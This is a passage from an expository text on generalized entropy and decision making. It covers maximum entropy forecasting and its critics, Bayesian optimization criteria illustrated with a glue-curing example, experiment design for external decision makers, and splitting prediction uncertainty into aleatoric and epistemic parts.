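Zero-one loss gave a new method, the *maximum entropy machine*. Finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data is computationally intractable in general, but the worst-case problem is convex. For two labels, the machine computes a score $s$ from the features and predicts the first label with probability $(1+s)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1. Its predictions are random near the boundary between the labels and deterministic further away. In tests on six datasets, it had the lowest error rate, or tied for the lowest, on four. It had a lower error rate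 than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier at the time, on five datasets, but on the sixth its error rate was 7% and the support vector machine's was 3%.

The guarantee covers only distributions in the chosen set, and new cases will not have exactly the same features as the sample. Farnia and Tse bounded the extra worst-case loss from learning with a sample of $n$ examples, in a setting with one label function. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

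### Too much caution

Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticize maximum entropy. They warn that anyone who justifies it by the worst case must also accept the problems of worst-case rules. One problem is that these rules ignore how plausible the worst case is. Suppose an inspector knows that between 5% and 50% of a supplier's parts are faulty. The maximum entropy report is 0.5, which loses 1 bit at every fault rate. Reporting 0.25 would lose only 0.494 bits if the true rate were 5%, but 1.208 bits if it were 50%. An inspector who thinks a 50% rate unlikely therefore has good reason to prefer 0.25.

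The results also depend on how outcomes and losses are recorded. With no information, maximum entropy gives a fault a probability of 1/2 if the outcomes are faulty and sound, but 2/3 if they are cracked, warped and sound. For continuous quantities, the answer depends on the base measure. The way losses are recorded can also change the robust scrap-or-ship decision, although it never changed the Bayes action. The robust action was to scrap 40% of the time in the original books, but it is always to scrap in the accountant's books, where scrapping any part costs 6 euros and shipping a faulty one costs 10.

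One response is to apply the worst-case rule to the divergence instead of the loss. Losses that depend only on the outcome then cancel, and the inspector should scrap 40% of the time under both sets of books. For fault rates from 5% to 50%, the best report becomes about 0.25, and its expected log loss never exceeds the entropy by more than 0.21 bits. Grünwald and Dawid extend their minimax results to this version of the game. For log loss, the value of the game is the largest mutual information between the unknown distribution and the outcome that any prior over $\Gamma$ can produce. But the inspector still has to decide which fault rates belong in $\Gamma$, and a rate he barely believes possible counts as much as one he thinks likely.

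### The conflict with conditioning

The other objection is that maximizing entropy can contradict Bayesian updating. Grünwald and Dawid cite Seidenfeld and Uffink for this, and accept that the problem carries over to generalized entropy, as a referee remarked.

A spinner that shows 1, 2 or 3 is enough to produce the conflict. With no information, maximum entropy gives each number a probability of 1/3. Suppose someone then learns the spinner's long-run average. If $r$ is the factor from one number to the next, the new probability of a 2 is

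$$\frac{1}{1/r+1+r}.$$

This probability is 1/3 when $r=1$ (an average of 2) and less than 1/3 otherwise. It is about 0.268 when the average is 1.5 or 2.5. So before learning the average, the person knows that the probability of a 2 will either fall or stay the same. Under conditioning, a probability that might fall must also be able to rise, because the posteriors average to the prior. Maximum entropy and conditioning can therefore agree only if the person was already certain that the average was 2.

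A Bayesian would instead start with a prior over the spinner's possible distributions. If that prior is uniform, learning that the average is 2 raises the probability of a 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, and learning that it is 2.5 lowers it to 1/4. Over all possible averages, the expected probability remains 1/3.

A defender can reply that the maximum entropy distribution is meant as a report that minimizes the worst-case expected loss in the game, not as a posterior. Someone who has a prior over the spinner's distributions doesn't need that protection. This reply answers the objection for a forecaster who cannot form such a prior, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that maximum entropy shows what one should believe.

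Neither objection affects the duality between the two rules, which is a theorem about losses. When the theorem's conditions hold, the maximum entropy distribution of a closed convex set is the only report with the smallest worst-case log loss over that set. This is true whatever the forecaster believes and whatever their reason for reporting it. In any series of rolls that averages 4.5, the exponential report has an average log loss of 2.328 bits per roll, however often each face appears. If the information was slightly wrong and the rolls average 4.4, the loss is 2.381 bits per roll.

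## Choosing experiments and measuring a model's uncertainty

The expected information gain measures the value of a single test, so someone choosing between tests can calculate it for each one and run the test with the highest value. *Bayesian optimization* does this for functions that take a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as a glue's strength at each curing temperature. An engineer starts with a distribution over the possible functions, tests the glue at one temperature, updates the distribution and picks the next temperature. When the budget runs out, she takes a final action.

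Neiswanger and colleagues choose each test by the expected drop in generalized entropy. Let $f$ be the unknown function, $D$ the data so far, $A$ the set of final actions and $y$ the reading from a test at temperature $t$. The value of the test is

$$\inf_{a\in A}\mathbb E\big[L(f,a)\mid D\big]-\mathbb E_y\Big[\inf_{a\in A}\mathbb E\big[L(f,a)\mid D,(t,y)\big]\Big].$$

This is the earlier $G_L$ for a test the engineer can choose. Particular choices of loss and action set give three standard criteria from Bayesian optimization.

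### Three criteria and their final actions

*Entropy search* suits an engineer who will report a distribution for some property of the function and be scored by log loss. If that property is the location of the peak, the best test is the one that, on average, most reduces the Shannon entropy of the posterior over that location.

An engineer will recommend one temperature, and her loss is minus the glue's strength at that temperature. Her Bayes action is the temperature with the highest expected strength. The value of a test, called the *knowledge gradient*, is the average amount by which the test raises that highest expected strength.

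*Expected improvement* uses the same loss, but the engineer may recommend only a temperature she has tested. If $s$ is the best strength so far and the readings have no error, a test at $t$ is worth the average of $\max(f(t)-s,\,0)$.

Suppose a test at 20 degrees gave a strength of 10 megapascals (MPa), three curves remain possible, and the budget allows one more error-free test.

| Test at | Strength under curve 1 (probability 0.5) | Curve 2 (0.4) | Curve 3 (0.1) | Entropy search (bits) | Knowledge gradient (MPa) | Expected improvement (MPa) |
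|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 13 | 10 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 40° | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 50° | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.469 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Each criterion picks a different temperature. Entropy search picks 30 degrees, where a test should most reduce the engineer's uncertainty about the location of the peak. The knowledge gradient picks 50 degrees. A test there has only a 10% chance of changing her recommendation, but if it does, the strength rises from 12 to 20. Expected improvement picks 40 degrees, where she already knows what the reading will be.

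The test at 40 degrees therefore gives no information. It is worth 2 MPa only because it allows her to recommend that temperature. Neiswanger and colleagues' proof for expected improvement adds one temperature to the action set with each test, so the criterion compares the entropies of two different decision problems. If the action set stayed fixed at the temperatures already tested and readings were error-free, every further test would be worth nothing. The proof is exact only for error-free readings. When readings are noisy, expected improvement treats a lucky reading as exact, whereas the engineer's posterior would discount it.

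All three criteria score each test as if it were the last, which is optimal if only one test remains but can fail badly otherwise. For the earlier instrument whose two lamps were informative only together, such a criterion gives each lamp a value of zero, whatever the loss, and so gives no reason to look at either.

### New final actions

The same formula covers tasks for which nobody had designed a criterion. Suppose the engineer may recommend two temperatures and the firm will use whichever turns out better. Before any further test, her best pair is 40 and 50 degrees, with an expected strength of 12.8 MPa. The pair 30 and 40 gives only 12.5 MPa. Although 50 degrees has by far the lowest expected strength of the three, it is a better second choice than 30 because it does well where 40 does badly.

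Neiswanger and colleagues tested three tasks of this kind in 2022:

- In *top-k optimization with diversity*, the final action names several inputs. The loss is minus the sum of their function values and of the distances between them.
- In *level-set estimation*, the action declares which points lie above each of several thresholds. Declaring a point above the threshold $c$ earns $f(x)-c$, which is negative if the declaration is wrong.
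- In *sequence search*, the action names inputs whose function values should match a given list, with squared error as the loss.

To choose a test, the method simulates a set of possible readings, assigns a separate final action to each, and adjusts the test and all these actions together by gradient descent. This requires a loss that varies smoothly and depends on the function at finitely many points. Choosing one test on a two-dimensional benchmark function took 6.9 seconds on average, compared with 6.6 for the knowledge gradient and 0.5 for expected improvement.

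They compared their method with random tests, with testing wherever the prediction was most uncertain, and with the knowledge gradient. In a search for five separate peaks, their method divided its tests among all five, while the knowledge gradient put most of its tests on the highest. For level sets, they also compared it with a standard criterion that tests where the classification is most doubtful. Their method placed its tests along the boundaries of both level sets and classified points more accurately, including on a satellite map of night lights in Pennsylvania. For sequence search, they looked for five places with vaccination rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent, on a map that a neural network had learned from county data. Their method had the lowest loss here too.

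The level-set result is the most convincing because it was scored by accuracy, which was not the loss the method minimized. In the other two tasks, the score was the loss the method minimized, and none of the rival methods targeted it, so some advantage was to be expected.

### Training the design and the action together

Most of the difficulty in these calculations comes from the minimum inside the average, since every simulated dataset needs its own posterior and its own best action. Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *ACTION-BED*, move the minimum outside. The inspector did the same when he chose a report for every possible reading before the test. If $\alpha$ is a rule that assigns an action to each dataset $d$, then under mild conditions

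$$\mathbb E_d\Big[\min_a\mathbb E\big[L(x,a)\mid d\big]\Big]=\min_\alpha\mathbb E\big[L(x,\alpha(d))\big].$$

Rossa and colleagues train two neural networks on simulated experiments to make the average loss small, without calculating a posterior. One network chooses each measurement, and the other uses the finished dataset to choose a final action. The networks can also learn to plan several measurements ahead.

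In one experiment, the task was to locate two hidden sources from 30 measurements of signal strength. Rossa and colleagues' method, which fits the design to the loss, had a mean squared error of 0.0055. Deep adaptive design (DAD), an established method that maximizes information gain, took about as long to train and had an error of 0.056. ALINE, a newer method that also maximizes information gain, reached 0.0021 with two and a half times the computation. Fitting the design to the loss can therefore give a worse result than maximizing information gain if the second method optimizes its target better.

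When they replaced squared error with a loss that rewards very precise estimates, their designs gathered about 16% more information than ALINE's and 32% more than DAD's on a lower-bound estimate, even though ALINE and DAD optimize information directly. Much of the difference between these methods comes from how easy each target is to optimize in practice.

### When someone else acts on the data

An observation never raises the expected loss of someone who takes a Bayes action afterwards, but it can if somebody else decides by a different rule. Suppose the inspector works in the better factory, where one part in ten is faulty, and a cautious manager scraps every part with a fault probability above 0.3. Without a test, the manager ships everything, at an expected loss of 0.40 euros per part. A "faulty" reading raises the fault probability to 0.31, so the manager scraps the part even though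 it is probably sound. Testing therefore raises the expected loss to 1.16 euros.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) splits such a loss into the expected loss if the experimenter took the Bayes action (here 0.40 euros) and the average excess caused by the actual rule (here 0.76 euros). When the other party issues a report under log loss, the excess is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the experimenter's posterior to that report.

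They also prove a result for problems with finitely many outcomes and rules that depend on the data only through the experimenter's posterior. Under such a rule, a more informative experiment, in Blackwell's sense, never raises the expected loss if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the posterior. The manager's expected loss isn't concave, because it jumps from 1.20 to 4.20 euros as the fault probability passes 0.3, and a concave function can't jump at a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Since every generalized entropy is concave, no choice of loss would make the usual criteria rank experiments correctly for this manager.

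In one of their simulations, a manufacturer may inspect up to 30 batches from a lot before a consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer suspects 4 of the lot's 16 zones and wants to be at least 80% sure that the lot is good. A plan that took the consumer's suspicions and threshold into account sent 96% of its first five inspections to the suspected zones, and its average loss was 0.265. Another plan, designed as if the manufacturer would make the decision, stopped as soon as the manufacturer was satisfied. The consumer then rejected more than 99% of the lots, and the loss was 0.648, worse than the 0.524 from inspecting at random.

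### Splitting a prediction's uncertainty

Researchers in machine learning also use entropy to describe how uncertain a prediction is and why. They call uncertainty *aleatoric* if it comes from chance and *epistemic* if it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. A common way to separate the two applies to models with uncertain parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network:

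$$\underbrace{H(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome $y$ and the parameters. In practice, people often train several networks and treat each as one possible value of $\theta$. Suppose two networks predict that a part is faulty with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. If both networks predict 0.5, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

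In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the equation but argue that its terms are misnamed. The table illustrates their objections with the example of an inspector who is about to examine the first part from a new supplier. It gives three beliefs he might hold about the supplier's fault rate, with entropies in bits.

| Belief about the fault rate | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
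|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Either 0 or 1, with even odds | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wimmer and colleagues think total uncertainty should rise when a belief about the rate spreads out around the same average, but here it stays at 1 bit. They also think epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when every rate is equally likely, since that belief is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but it is greatest in the last row, where the inspector has ruled out all but two rates. They object to the aleatoric term because it averages over the inspector's current belief. In the middle row it is 0.721 bits, but the true value could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

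The decision behind log loss explains the first two results. All three beliefs give the same forecast for the next part, so they have the same expected loss. The epistemic term is the value of learning the fault rate before making that forecast, which is greatest when the rate would determine whether the part is faulty. The beliefs differ when the next two parts must be forecast together, with entropies of 2, 1.918 and 1 bit. Mutual information therefore measures how much ignorance of the rate increases the expected loss of a single forecast, and Wimmer and colleagues are right that it does not measure the ignorance itself.

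### Splits for other losses

The choice of forecast and loss then becomes part of the definition. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, propose building the measures from any proper scoring rule. If $p_\theta$ is the forecast for a known $\theta$ and $\bar p$ is the average forecast, the split becomes

$$H_L(\bar p)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[H_L(p_\theta)\big]+\mathbb E_\theta\big[D_L(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p)\big].$$

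This is the earlier result that the average hindsight value of an observation equals the expected information gain, with $\theta$ as the observation. For an inspector who thinks all fault rates are equally likely, it gives:

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (bits) | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 28% |
| Squared error | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 33% |
| Scrap or ship (euros) | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 40% |
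| Zero-one | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

A statement such as "most of this uncertainty is epistemic" may therefore be true for one user of a model and false for another.

Hofman and colleagues also consider learners that keep a set of possible distributions without weighting them. One existing proposal takes the largest entropy in the set as the total uncertainty, the smallest as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. If the fault rate could be anything, the largest entropy is 1 bit and the smallest is 0, so all the uncertainty is epistemic, as Wimmer and colleagues would want for complete ignorance. However, Hofman and colleagues note that measures defined by such differences lack most of the properties researchers want.

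*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and recommends giving up the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". It finds that researchers have used "aleatoric" for four quantities that generally differ: the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the evaluation data, the entropy that would remain after infinite data, and the average in the equation above.

The paper instead focuses on how much the generalized entropy of a given decision would fall with more data. That reduction depends on how the model learns and how the data is collected. If the inspector samples parts only from the morning shift, he won't learn the evening shift's fault rate, however many he samples. His uncertainty about that rate is irreducible under this sampling plan, but he could reduce it by sampling the evening shift too.

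### What the BALD score estimates

The epistemic term is also a criterion for choosing data. In *active learning*, someone repeatedly picks the example whose label would be most useful for training a model. The *BALD score*, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is the expected information gain about the model's parameters from the next label. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits Houlsby and co-authors with rewriting this gain in terms of entropies of the label. These are far easier to calculate than entropies of the parameters, because a label has few possible values and a network may have millions of parameters.

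*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats the BALD score as an estimate, which may be poor, of how much a prediction's entropy will fall in the long run. Many researchers read it as the actual reduction. Suppose half of the new supplier's parts are faulty, but the inspector begins with all fault rates equally likely. The first part is faulty, so his probability that the next one is faulty rises to 2/3. The entropy of that prediction is 0.918 bits, and its BALD score is 0.197 bits. But as he learns the true rate, the entropy will rise to 1 bit, so the long-run reduction is −0.082 bits.

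The score is more accurate as an estimate of how much he will learn about the fault rate from one more part. That gain averages 0.123 bits over the parts the supplier actually sends. The score is still too high because he overestimates the chance of another faulty part, but the error is 0.074 bits instead of 0.279.

The paper's simulations are consistent with this. They used two simple models, one for tosses of a fair coin and one for draws from a normal distribution, trained on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations, with results averaged over 50 random seeds. With few observations, the score could be far from the long-run reduction in predictive entropy. It was closer to the true one-step information gain about the parameters. Both errors shrank with more data.

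This may explain why BALD works well in active learning. In the paper's comparisons, picking examples by BALD led to more accurate models than picking them by the total entropy of their predictions, although total entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run reduction. Someone choosing the next label needs to know how much the model will learn from that label, and total entropy is also high for examples whose labels are random. The paper does not claim the pattern holds in every setting.

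### A certain model can be wrong

An entropy is an average under the belief it describes. If the outcome follows $p^*$ and someone acts on $p$, they expect to lose $H_L(p)$ but on average actually lose

$$H_L(p^*)+D_L(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

Suppose a model gives each part a fault probability of 0.99 when half of the parts are faulty. The entropy of each prediction is 0.081 bits, but the average log loss is 3.329 bits. If the model instead gives 0.8 and the true rate is 0.9, the entropy is 0.722 bits and the average loss is lower, at 0.522 bits.

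In some models, a badly wrong prediction does not increase the uncertainty. A Gaussian process, the usual model in Bayesian optimization, treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal. If its settings are fixed, the width of its predictions depends only on the inputs at which the engineer has tested the glue, so a reading ten times lower than predicted narrows them exactly as much as an ordinary one.

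A wrong belief also distorts the choice of tests. If the engineer had mistakenly ruled out curve 3, she would be sure that the strength at 50 degrees was 5 MPa. Entropy search, the knowledge gradient and expected improvement would all assign zero value to a test there, so she would never discover the 20 MPa peak, and no calculation within her model could show that she had missed it.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges this limit. It shows that a model's entropy is the best estimate of its actual loss, in squared error, for someone who already trusts the model's distribution over its parameters, but that estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate for anyone else. The paper therefore argues that a model must be evaluated against outcomes from outside the model, using the loss of the action it recommends. It adds that the outside data may also have flaws.

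The engineer therefore has to test some temperatures that are worthless by her criterion. This limit applies to every generalized entropy, not just to Shannon entropy and log loss. It is a reason not to treat low entropy as a sign that a prediction is reliable.

### Choosing a loss before the use is known

There is good evidence for fitting the experiment to the final decision when that decision is known. In Rossa and colleagues' hardest simulation, a double pendulum with unknown masses and lengths, DAD gathered slightly more information by their estimates than the method fitted to the decision, but its mean squared error was almost twice as large (0.00021 against 0.00011).

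In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) measured what happens when the fit is wrong. They worked with losses whose Bayes action is a mean or a weighted mean, which removes the inner minimization. In one experiment they learned a curve from 3 initial points and 25 chosen ones. They used either squared error or a version that weights errors far more heavily where the curve is high. The table gives the average losses over 25 runs.

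| How they chose the points | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| For squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| For weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each criterion performed best under its own loss. Under the other loss, the plain criterion was still much better than random choice, while the specialized one was worse. This result comes from a single curve, and neither criterion used log loss, but it suggests that a specialized design is riskier when others will reuse the data.

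Log loss and the Brier score are both cautious choices because they give some weight to every decision threshold, including those of future users. A reason to prefer log loss over the Brier score is Shannon's two-stage rule, which makes the value of the data independent of how later users divide up their questions.

*Active Inference with People* (2026) follows Lindley in using information gain only for experiments that seek knowledge, and uses expected utility when some results are better than others, as in a clinical trial. It warns that always giving the treatment that currently looks best leaves possibly better ones untested. A trial's designers may therefore have to value both the health of present patients and information that could help later ones.

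People often know something about who will use their data. Iqbal and Rainforth allow for this by averaging the loss over the rules that users might follow, or by guarding against the worst of them. Suppose the inspector doesn't know which threshold the manager uses and thinks any value from 0 to 1 equally likely. At a fault probability of $r$, the manager then scraps the part with probability $r$, so the expected loss in euros is

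$$r\times6(1-r)+(1-r)\times4r=10\,r(1-r).$$

This function is concave, although the expected loss for any single threshold strictly between 0 and 1, except 0.6, is not. The test now lowers the average loss in the better factory from 0.90 to 0.75 euros. The inspector's uncertainty about the manager also gives a familiar entropy, ten times the variance. A different belief about the threshold would give a different function, and only a rather specific belief would give Shannon entropy.

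Even under log loss, someone has to decide which outcome matters. In another experiment by Rossa and colleagues, a system could look at only five small patches of a handwritten digit before naming it. When DAD chose patches to be informative about the whole image, a classifier named 82% of the digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 95% with a related method that chose patches to be informative about the digit's label, and to 97% with their own method, which minimized the log loss of the label directly. Much of an image's entropy concerns slant, thickness and noise, which someone who only needs to read the digit doesn't need to know. The choice of outcome may not explain the whole gap in accuracy, though, because the methods also optimize their targets differently.
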